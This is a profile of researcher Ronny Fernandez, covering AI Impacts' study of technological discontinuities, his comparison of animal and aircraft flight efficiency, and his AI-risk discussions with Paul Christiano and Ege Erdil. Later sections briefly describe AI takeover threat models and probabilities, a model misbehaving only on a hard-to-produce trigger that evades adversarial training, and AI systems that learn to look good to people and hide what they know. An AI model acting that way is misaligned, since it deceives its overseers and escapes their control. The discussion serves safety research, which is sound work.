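# Ronny Fernandez on AI forecasting, technological discontinuities and rationality

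## Fernandez's career and AI Impacts' study of sudden technological progress

Ronny Fernandez is a researcher and teacher who works on AI forecasting and Bayesian reasoning, which means holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. His main published research is a 2020 comparison of the energy efficiency of animal and aircraft flight. He wrote it at AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical and survey evidence to help forecast AI development. He has also publicly debated AI risk with Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, two prominent researchers in that field, and he comments and announces classes on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. His output is small, and much of it is joint work or comments on other people's posts.

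Advising another LessWrong user years later, Fernandez recalled that he found the forum in 2009, liked it, and collected a lot of downvotes. People told him, more or less, to closely read the Sequences, a long series of essays that the forum's regulars take as common ground, most of them by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He did, and by his own account it basically worked. Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, lists obesity, US shipping law and game theory among the forum's subjects, with AI and its effects on humanity's future as the biggest.

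Lightcone is LessWrong's parent organisation and took that name in October 2021, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). It also runs Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, for conferences and research programmes, which LessWrong dates to 2023. Fernandez writes curation notices on LessWrong, which are comments in which a curator explains why the site is featuring a post. LessWrong's *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group* names him as one of eight organisers of a Tuesday group that reads the Sequences together at Lighthaven, and on some evenings he has added a class on Bayesian basics.

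His flight study appeared in 2020, the same year as most of a much larger AI Impacts project that searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) names Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as primary authors and thanks many other researchers without naming them. In its list of work published in 2020, AI Impacts (2020) credits the same four people for the project and names Fernandez as primary author of the flight comparison only. He may be among the unnamed helpers, but neither credit ties him to any of the results that follow. They are his colleagues' work, and they show what kind of evidence the group thought could bear on AI.

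### Measuring a jump in years

AI forecasters disagree about whether AI will reach human-level ability gradually or in a large jump. AI Impacts argued that if advanced AI comes with a large jump, it is more likely to arrive sooner than predicted, to shift power abruptly, and to be dangerous. In that case, working out how to prepare, or how to get a warning, also becomes more useful than extrapolating present trends to a date.

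Many people have argued from the nature of intelligence about whether AI will leap ahead suddenly. AI Impacts instead asked how often technologies of any kind have made sudden jumps. That frequency could serve as a starting estimate for AI, to be adjusted using evidence specific to AI. The team also hoped to learn where jumps occur, since some arguments for a leap in AI predict jumps in particular circumstances, such as in work that depends more on ideas than on materials.

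AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions for cases through questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, personal contacts, and a search of Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. About fifty of these were still unexamined or unfinished when the group wrote up its method. For each case, the researchers picked one or more specific metrics, mostly where data existed. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, they used "pounds of cotton ginned per person per day". They then compiled the record figures over time, using the best value they were confident of at each date.

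The next step was to decide what the trend had been up to each new record. A researcher judged by eye whether progress so far looked linear or exponential, and whether an old trend had given way to a new one. The past rate was then simply the average progress between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, with no fitted line. From there the size of a discontinuity follows by arithmetic:

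discontinuity = (new figure − last figure) ÷ (past progress per year) − years since the last figure

In the group's example, the last figure, from five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new development reaches 800 units. This gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, it picks out only progress that came earlier than expected. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the result is zero and the method records no discontinuity, however dramatic the change felt.

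The choice of curve matters even more. Suppose the same trend had been growing by 2 per cent a year instead of by 2 units. Going from 600 to 800 would then take about 14.5 years at the old rate, and the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to 9.5. The researchers had this problem with Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, which was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on Royal Navy warships. But warship sizes had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

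AI Impacts called a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was well-formed enough that the new point clearly broke from it. If so, the discontinuity counted as robust. This judgement is the most subjective part of the method and probably the most important. Book production shows why the label was necessary. The group had one figure every fifty or hundred years from AD 600 to 1800, and in data that sparse a point can easily land a century ahead of the best guess. The series contains four large discontinuities, none of them robust. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each measure as discontinuities of over a thousand years, most likely because little is known about earlier gins.

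### Ten events

The team examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. The team found 88 such discontinuities in total, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events account for those 14, since one event can affect several metrics at once.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
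|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of a military payload, and of passengers, across the Atlantic | 351 (payload) |
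| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The list is an odd mix of world-changing technologies and follies. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years, and the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Several famous inventions are missing. Penicillin produced no ten-year discontinuity in US syphilis deaths, and neither particle accelerators nor telecommunications bandwidth jumped by that much on any measure the team tried.

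The kind of metric is part of the explanation. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked what the researchers called product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a tower, which are desirable but aren't the product's main purpose. Those sixteen trends accounted for 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six other trends tracked something close to a product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day, and they accounted for two. A determined builder with money can beat a size record by a wide margin, but it is much harder to do that on a measure everyone in the business is already trying to improve. The categories are loose and the second group is tiny, so this is at most a hint, but it suggests that the chance of a jump in AI depends heavily on which measure of AI is used.

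Even a well-chosen metric can overstate how useful an invention is. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. That was an enormous advance for short notes, but a ship would still have delivered a letter of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust jump. On average, these jumps made up 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend and contributed 14 per cent of its total progress. The 32 per cent figure does not carry over to AI, or to technology at large, because the team looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, including by asking the public for examples of abrupt progress. This method finds more jumps than a random sample of trends would, so AI Impacts offered its rates as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. However, the team studied some trends over short periods only and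 could have missed jumps outside them. It also expected many small mistakes in the data.

Discontinuities also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. With YBa2Cu3O7, the annual rise in the record temperature for superconductors went from 0.41 kelvin to 5.7. The team made this observation quickly and wanted someone to check it. If it holds, the change in rate may matter more than the jump itself, since a forecaster who has just seen a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards.

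### How smooth progress turns into a jump

The 1919 flight is the most instructive of the ten because aeroplanes made no sudden advance that year. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, when the Wright brothers' Flyer could reach about 30 miles per hour. The fastest liners did not average that speed until around 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been some six years ahead of the ships, too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity.

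Early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest useful flight across the ocean is about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years their speed grew faster than that of ships without affecting the transatlantic record. When their range was finally long enough for the crossing, the record jumped in a single day to reflect all those years of gains in speed. Fairly steady trends in range and speed had combined to produce a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

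Ballistic missiles are a stricter example. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest takes about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the group's series for military payloads, from 1945, flew at 288 knots, so any ballistic missile able to make the crossing had to be more than twenty times as fast. An observer in the early 1950s who watched rockets improve could have seen this coming. This is encouraging because it suggests that when a threshold causes a jump, the underlying trends may make it possible to anticipate it.

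### The AI cases

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI directly, and neither contained a discontinuity of ten years. The first involved AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet photo-labelling contest persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. AI Impacts compared AlexNet's error rate with results from the previous two years of the contest, and repeated the comparison using the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of trend on all three measures. For chess, the team used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. That curve is so smooth that a point in 2008, four years ahead of trend, stands out.

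The chess result is solid. The AlexNet result is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, two years of contests are barely enough to establish a trend. Second, a threshold measured in years of progress at the old rate is much harder to meet in a fast field than in a slow one. Ten years of progress at the old rate might add a modest length to the record bridge span, but in image recognition it could eliminate most of the remaining errors. Error rates can't fall below zero, so they may not have room for a ten-year jump.

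A recent case raises the same difficulty. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI tested that description against the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Most of them test how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

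Seven months is far too small to record as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definitions, at about a seventeenth of the ten years needed for a "moderate" one. But the trend was little more than a year old, so a ten-year jump would have meant roughly eight times all the progress on it so far. Seven months is large relative to the length of the trend, and the departure from trend looks real because the whole interval lies above zero. AI Impacts' scale was built for records that run over decades and centuries, and it is of little use in a field where seven months can separate one generation of models from the next.

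The choice of metric matters here as much as it did for the telegraph. Epoch AI could not tell how much Mythos Preview had advanced the finding of software flaws, as opposed to their exploitation. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May, which looks like a spike. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so this funding may explain some of the increase. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that several AI scanners had already checked, and raised four false alarms.

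## Comparing the energy efficiency of animals and aircraft

Evolution and engineers have both produced things that fly, pump blood and detect light, and engineers are now trying to build minds, which evolution produced long ago. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* is a plan to look at the other cases for patterns that might also apply to AI. It lists 32 candidate problems, from jumping to liver function. For each one, the group wanted to know how long engineers took to match evolution's best design and then to double its performance, what the progress curve looked like around the time they matched it, and how much energy or mass the first equally good machine needed. The more similar the answers were across problems, the more strongly the researchers would expect AI to fit the same pattern.

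Flight is the only one of the 32 in the group's list of work for 2020. Fernandez's study of it, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), compares two animals with nine machines. Katja Grace, who edited the pages, summed up the result in *Flights of wonder* (2020) as "Evolution mostly won." The animals' advantage is less than tenfold on one metric and several thousandfold on the other.

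Distance per energy is how far a flyer travels on a unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ). Mass-distance per energy multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, and its unit is the kilogram-metre per joule (kg·m/J). Biologists use the same quantity upside down. Their "cost of transport", as Lit Hub's *On the Speed of Animals, Airborne and Earthbound* explains, is the energy an animal spends divided by the product of its mass and the distance it covers, and it allows comparisons between unrelated species. The two metrics differ only by the flyer's mass:

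distance per energy = mass-distance per energy ÷ mass

If two flyers have the same mass-distance per energy and one weighs a thousandth as much as the other, the lighter one flies a thousand times as far per kilojoule.

AI Impacts chose the flyers informally. The team began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. It picked the two animals because both fly long distances but have very different bodies. All three flyers had surprisingly similar mass times distance per unit of energy, so the team looked for machines whose builders cared about fuel use. It found paramotors (paragliders with a propeller strapped to the pilot's back), the pedal-powered MacCready Gossamer Albatross, which crossed the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on less than a gallon of fuel. It added several other planes "for reasons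 that are now obscure", including the Vickers Vimy, the type of bomber in which Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in 1919. The team also wanted to include microdrones but found no data.

### The albatross and the airliner

For the albatross, Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, started from a measured average ground speed of 12 metres per second. An earlier study of free-ranging birds had put their total energy use at 3,354 kilojoules a day, or 1.83 times the basal metabolic rate, which is what the body burns at rest. That makes the basal rate 1,833 kilojoules a day. Flying costs 2.35 times as much, or about 0.050 kilojoules a second, so:

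12 m/s ÷ 0.050 kJ/s = 240 m/kJ

Adult birds weigh between 5.9 and 12.7 kilograms. Multiplying the distance flown per joule by those weights gives 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J. The range comes entirely from body weight, because the calculation assumes that a 12.7-kilogram bird burns no more energy than one half its size. The top figure is therefore probably too high and the bottom one too low.

Fernandez (2020) calculated the Boeing's energy use from its fuel consumption on a medium-haul flight, 10.77 kilograms per kilometre, and a typical energy content for aviation fuel, 44 megajoules per kilogram. This gives 474 megajoules per kilometre, or 0.0021 m/kJ. He did not know how much the aircraft weighed during the fuel measurement, so he used its empty weight (183,523 kilograms) for a low estimate of 0.39 kg·m/J and its maximum take-off weight (396,893 kilograms) for a high estimate of 0.83 kg·m/J. The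 low estimate is slightly too low, because the empty weight excludes the fuel the aircraft must carry to fly.

Setting the albatross's worst figure against the 747's best puts evolution ahead by a factor of 1.7. The opposite pairing gives 7.7.

He treated the other flyers the same way, combining the most favourable inputs for a high estimate and the least favourable for a low one. Some inputs were crude. *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* estimates energy use at 25 to 49 kilojoules a second from the motor's power, and at 55 from its hourly fuel use. Neither estimate seemed clearly better, so Fernandez kept the full range. For the Vimy, he had to assume that the engines turned between 15 and 30 per cent of the fuel's energy into power. No flyer's high and low estimates differ by as much as a factor of ten.

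| Flyer | Mass-distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.25–0.50 | 0.073–0.092 |
| MacCready Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.081–0.25 | 0.025–0.05 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
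| Paramotor | 0.058–0.10 | 0.36 |
| Wright Model B | 0.036–0.12 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.080–0.18 |

Evolution leads in mass-distance per energy only because of one bird. The monarch butterfly ranks sixth of eleven by the midpoint of its range of estimates, behind a Second World War fighter plane.

### Weight and wind

The monarch butterfly travels roughly 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine, a model aeroplane called the Spirit of Butts' Farm. Almost all of this difference comes from body weight. A monarch weighs about 0.6 grams before its migration, while *Energy efficiency of The Spirit of Butt’s Farm* (Fernandez, 2020) lists the aeroplane's weight as 2.7 kilograms dry and 5.0 kilograms fully fuelled. At the middle of each range, the butterfly goes about 11,000 times as far on a kilojoule and is about 6,400 times lighter. That leaves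 a factor of 1.7 for everything else about the butterfly's design, which is well within the error. At the pessimistic end of the monarch's range, the aeroplane has the better mass-distance per energy.

AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) describes its figures as very rough and its sources as confusing. The team found no usable measurement of the monarch's energy use in flight, so it used one from another species. For the high estimate, it assumed that the butterfly soars on air currents 85 per cent of the time, as observers had recorded on one especially good day in Ontario, and cruises under its own power for the rest. Soaring roughly quadruples the estimate, which would be about 143,000 m/kJ for cruising alone.

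AI Impacts counted only the energy that a flyer spent, so it excluded the wind's contribution and did not penalise gliding. A factor of four hardly matters for the monarch, where the gap is in the thousands, but the wind could account for the albatross's entire lead over the 747, which is only a factor of 1.7 to 7.7.

A rough check comes from aerodynamics. In level flight the wings have to produce lift equal to the flyer's weight, and doing so creates drag. The energy needed per metre is that drag divided by the efficiency with which the flyer turns fuel or food into thrust. With *g* for the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s², this rearranges to:

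mass-distance per energy = efficiency × (lift ÷ drag) ÷ *g*

A large airliner has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17 and an overall efficiency of around a third, which gives roughly 0.6 kg·m/J, the middle of Fernandez's range for the 747. The same calculation doesn't match the albatross's 2.2 kg·m/J nearly as well. Muscle turns about a fifth of its energy into work, so the bird would need a lift-to-drag ratio above 100 to reach that figure in still air. Real albatrosses manage about 20, which would put them at about 0.4 kg·m/J, no better than the airliner. Most of evolution's advantage here seems to come from the bird's skill at taking energy from moving air, which is a real achievement but a different one from efficient flight.

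Distance per energy varies more than a hundred-million-fold across the eleven flyers, while mass-distance per energy varies about fiftyfold by the middle estimates. AI Impacts took the narrow spread as some evidence that this range of performance is natural "for some reason", and that a more determined effort would not easily get far beyond it. The aerodynamic formula supports this because mass does not appear on its right-hand side, efficiency cannot exceed one, and even the best sailplanes have lift-to-drag ratios of only about 60. A flyer could beat the 747 on this metric, but not by a factor of a thousand in still air.

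AI Impacts cautioned, however, that eleven flyers are a small sample and that neither evolution nor any engineer was trying to maximise these metrics alone. The Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person, and an albatross's body has to do more than fly. AI Impacts therefore thought it plausible that either evolution or engineers could do far better by aiming directly at the metrics. The table shows how little engineers cared about distance per energy, which fell about sixtyfold between the Wright Flyer and the 747 because airlines wanted to move hundreds of people and the aircraft became a thousand times heavier. Mass-distance per energy rose about fifteenfold over the same period.

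A later entry, AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), which does not credit Fernandez, gives this solar-powered drone 111.7 kg·m/J, about 37 times the albatross's best figure. The calculation divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full battery, although the Zephyr recharges from sunlight, as Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* explains, and the flight lasted about 1,500 hours, or 62 days. If the battery filled once a day, the figure drops to about 1.8, inside the albatross's range, and counting the power that went straight from the panels to the motors would lower it further. The albatross also draws energy from the wind, so the ranking depends on whether the comparison counts energy from sun and wind.

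### Evolution as a benchmark for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), cited the flight results to argue that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence about how soon human-level AI will arrive. People who expect it to take a long time often point out that the brain is far more efficient than any machine and that nobody fully understands how it works. Kokotajlo argued that evolution produces intricate and efficient designs by default, even where a crude one would serve human purposes. A bird as wasteful as an aeroplane would probably die quickly, yet aeroplanes work fine. The brain would therefore look just as efficient and mysterious whether AI was near or far.

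The early aircraft in the table support Fernandez's argument better than the modern ones. Per kilogram, a 747 is not so far behind an albatross in energy efficiency, whereas the Wright Flyer flew despite being between 23 and 136 times less efficient than an albatross.

Kokotajlo thought that engine power per unit of weight determined when powered flight arrived. He hired an assistant to compile the data, which showed that aeroplanes arrived at around the time engines matched bird muscle by this measure. By analogy, AI might arrive soon after neural networks match the brain in size and length of training. He called this weak evidence and wanted someone to check whether flight is typical, which is roughly what AI Impacts had planned to do with its other 31 problems. He also allowed that an argument from efficiency could be repaired by showing both that AI needs the property in question and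 that engineers won't achieve it soon. His best candidate for such a property was learning from few examples, though he suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about the energy efficiency of flight.

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that if brains are already highly efficient, human-level AI will use predictable, brain-like amounts of computation and data. This resembles the idea of a natural band, and it requires a constraint that plays the role lift and drag play in flight. Physics limits how little energy an elementary computation can use, but it is much less clear whether anything similar limits how much intelligence a given amount of computation can produce, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

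The best-known attempt to use such comparisons to forecast when transformative AI will arrive is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052, as Scott Alexander recounted in *Biological Anchors* (2022). One of her estimates of the computation required was the total performed by all animal brains during evolution. She also guessed that AI in 2020 was about 300 times worse than the brain, to within a factor of ten. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and the computation per watt of a graphics chip.

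David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of the reference points behind that guess had little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020, and would have produced a very similar estimate twenty years earlier or later. His objection, which Alexander publicised in *Open Thread 422* (2026), also applies to flight, since an albatross's efficiency has nothing to do with AI algorithms. The gap also changed within aviation. By the middle estimates, machines trailed the albatross by a factor of about 50 in 1903 and by less than 4 in the late 1980s. To apply the gap between evolution and engineering to AI, a forecaster would first have to know how mature AI is compared with aircraft, which is close to the question the forecast was supposed to answer.

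Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 projection of strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky distrusted biological estimates of the computation required, and he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant before the predicted date. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found Cotra's method useful for setting bounds. Setting bounds is a more defensible use of evolution. The brain is proof that its level of performance is physically possible, just as the albatross is proof that long flights on little food are, but we can't infer from either when engineers will match it.

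The biological estimates in Cotra's model have held up better since 2020 than the rest of it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that discarding all of them except the one for a human brain, working on tasks of hours to days, would barely have changed her forecast. Her large error was in the rate of progress. She expected the effective computation available for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved by 200 per cent a year instead of 30. Rerunning a later version of the model with the observed rates gives a forecast of 2030. Comparing finished designs, such as the albatross and the 747, provides no information about the rate of progress. AI Impacts originally planned to examine engineers' performance over time as well, which was probably the more valuable half of the plan for forecasting AI.

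## Arguments about AI risk with Paul Christiano and Nate Soares

Fernandez worked on whether advanced AI will go well, as well as when it will arrive. On 13 August 2019 he, Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed Christiano, who was then on the safety team at the AI company OpenAI. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) describes the interview as part of a project on "AI optimism", for which AI Impacts interviewed four relatively hopeful researchers. Rohin Shah, another of the four, noted afterwards that all four thought sudden jumps in AI were fairly unlikely.

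In the transcript of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, most of Fernandez's questions concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. Fernandez wanted to know why researchers there were far more pessimistic than Christiano about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.

### A tenth of the future

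Christiano estimated the harm from misalignment at "10% doominess", and Fernandez asked what he meant. Christiano explained that failure to align AI makes the future 10 per cent worse in expectation than it would otherwise be, and confirmed to Fernandez that this was a change in expected value. The figure is therefore not a probability of catastrophe, since it could come from a 10 per cent chance of losing everything or a 20 per cent chance of losing half. It covers only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to do so. Christiano said he had made the number up, and that it would be higher if AI came soon.

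He thought that a thousand people working full-time for twenty years might halve the loss. One more person might then prevent a thousandth of that 5 per cent, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value, which he considered well worth the effort.

His first reason for not going higher was that very few things can be this bad. If a hundred separate problems each reduced the future's value by a tenth, almost nothing would be left. He got stuck on the arithmetic, but 0.9 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about one part in 38,000. So the prior for any given problem, before looking at its details, should be low. This reasoning is fair for a problem picked at random, but it is weaker for AI, because it limits how many problems can be this bad without identifying them, and most shortlists would include building machines smarter than people.

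Christiano relied more on what he called "saving throws", after the dice rolls that let a character in a role-playing game escape harm. He argued that there might be no real problem, and that if there was one, developers might cope with it by trial and error or researchers might solve it on paper beforehand. If nobody solved it, people might decline to build systems that would destroy what they value. He also suggested that even an unaligned AI might not be so bad, though he didn't put much weight on that.

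He gave numbers for two of these. He put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at about two to one, and the chance of completely solving it on paper at one in three or better. Multiplying the two leaves a risk of about 44 per cent, so the other saving throws would have to remove more than three quarters of that to reach 10 per cent. Christiano didn't do this calculation himself, and he warned that he would give different numbers on another day. He also pointed out that the throws aren't independent. A society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build the dangerous system, although a partial solution on paper would make trial and error easier.

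### Leaving the problem to the next AI

Fernandez suspected that Christiano might be more optimistic than MIRI because he defined the problem more narrowly, and asked whether he and MIRI were talking about the same problem. Christiano thought they mostly were. He said the two sides would probably agree about which AIs in a given set were aligned if they could see everything the AIs did. The main difference was over an AI that builds another AI. If the second one wants to destroy everything, Christiano said, "that's the AI's fault", whereas MIRI would be more inclined to count preventing it as part of the original job.

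Fernandez said he wasn't sure why Christiano put this in terms of fault. It was a good objection, since assigning blame doesn't make the second AI less dangerous. Christiano answered that the first AI would be better placed to do the work. It would be smarter than today's researchers and know far more about the situation, so he thought their work now was less likely to decide the outcome. He wanted to leave the next generation of minds, most of them AIs, in roughly as good a position as people are in now. This only works if the first AI is aligned well enough to want a safe successor and has time to make one.

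Christiano used the same idea to reply to MIRI's analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures with goals of their own. He imagined deliberately breeding an animal somewhat smarter than humans that was also docile and friendly, and thought this might well work. By his account, MIRI answered that such an animal would not stay friendly if its intelligence changed radically. He didn't see why it had to, since it would only need to help breed a slightly smarter friendly animal. Neither side had made much progress in persuading the other on this.

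Earlier in the interview, Fernandez had asked how much Christiano would change his mind if aligning "prosaic" AI, the kind that extends current techniques, turned out to be impossible or nearly so. Christiano said that would depend on what he had learned. He would not find the lack of a method that works at every level of capability so damning. Proof that any such AI would kill everyone would be very bad news, but he still wouldn't be as pessimistic as MIRI, because people might not build it.

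Fernandez asked why it mattered so much whether anyone could explain the danger. Christiano replied that people don't want to build unaligned AI, and a clear argument that trial and error cannot work would give them much more to act on than a suspicion that it might fail. He thought MIRI's researchers regarded the difficulty as already known, and so took their failure to convince others as a bad sign. Christiano wasn't convinced himself, so he wasn't surprised that others weren't either.

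They disagreed about particular methods too. In adversarial training, an attacker looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the developers then train the model on those inputs. Christiano acknowledged that the attacker would never find the right input if the model misbehaved only on a signal that is easy to recognise but very hard to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. He thought researchers might solve this problem by inspecting the model's internals, or by asking the attacker only to show how the model could conceivably go wrong. He said MIRI considered this hopeless.

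Towards the end, Fernandez asked for people who understood all of MIRI's arguments and still expected developers to fix problems as they arose. Christiano had no good examples. He said most people in machine learning found MIRI's view "kind of incomprehensible", so few of the optimists had tested their optimism against it.

### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Seven years later, Christiano was heading the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying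 to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton's message was also grim.

The following week, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at about 10 per cent for the coming year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He put it near 50 per cent over three years if the AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

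The 10 per cent from 2019 is a share of the future's value, lost through one kind of failure at any time, while the 10 per cent from 2026 is the chance of a takeover within a single year. The matching numbers therefore don't show that his view stayed the same. His three-year figure, a 50 per cent chance of a takeover, is a better comparison. If a takeover destroyed only half of the future's value, that figure would mean an expected loss of 25 per cent, two and a half times his 2019 estimate, before counting any losses after the third year. His earlier view already implied some of that increase, since he had said that the loss would be larger if AI came soon.

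Christiano still hopes to leave the problem to the next AI. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control, and he hopes AIs will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving one another. In 2019 this hope was a reason he was less worried than MIRI. Now the plan would have to work within about a year, and he wants the companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen.

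### Faces and human values

Fernandez set out his views in 2022, in a conversation with the forecaster Ege Erdil about a post by Katja Grace that collected counterarguments to the usual case that AI threatens human survival. Fernandez didn't know at the time that the conversation would be published, so his remarks are more casual than an essay would be. He later agreed to its publication. He described himself as one of the people Grace was trying to talk down. He put the chance that artificial general intelligence would lead to an existential catastrophe at 60 or 70 per cent, "maybe even higher, if I'm being honest". Erdil had heard second-hand that Grace's figure was about 8 per cent.

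Even so, Fernandez thought Grace's argument about values was strong. Pessimists often argue that human values are so complicated that an AI would learn them slightly wrong, and that a slightly wrong version would be worthless once a powerful system pursued it. Grace replied that what makes something look like a human face is also complicated, yet machine learning produces convincing faces and never leaves out the nose. Fernandez had known this argument for at least three years and thought the responses to it were poor.

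Erdil had two objections. First, a face generator that fails once in a million tries does no harm, and its makers can correct it, but people might not get a second try with a very powerful AI. Second, training on human approval teaches a system to produce what looks good to people, which may differ from what is good.

Fernandez made the second objection more precise. He argued that people can judge a picture of a face almost flawlessly but are much worse at judging whether a plan will turn out well, or even whether a diamond is still in a locked room, since everything they can see may suggest it is there after it has gone. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows in such cases "eliciting latent knowledge". Fernandez concluded that Grace had shifted the difficulty from the complexity of human values to this problem.

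He also suggested a way around it. Developers could train a model to score possible states of the world, giving high scores only to those that people were confident were good, and low scores wherever people were unsure or disagreed. Erdil answered that an AI could propose a world that people felt sure about. Fernandez completed the point with "Ah, and I'm wrong." His scheme would still give a bad world a high score if people were mistakenly confident that it was good.

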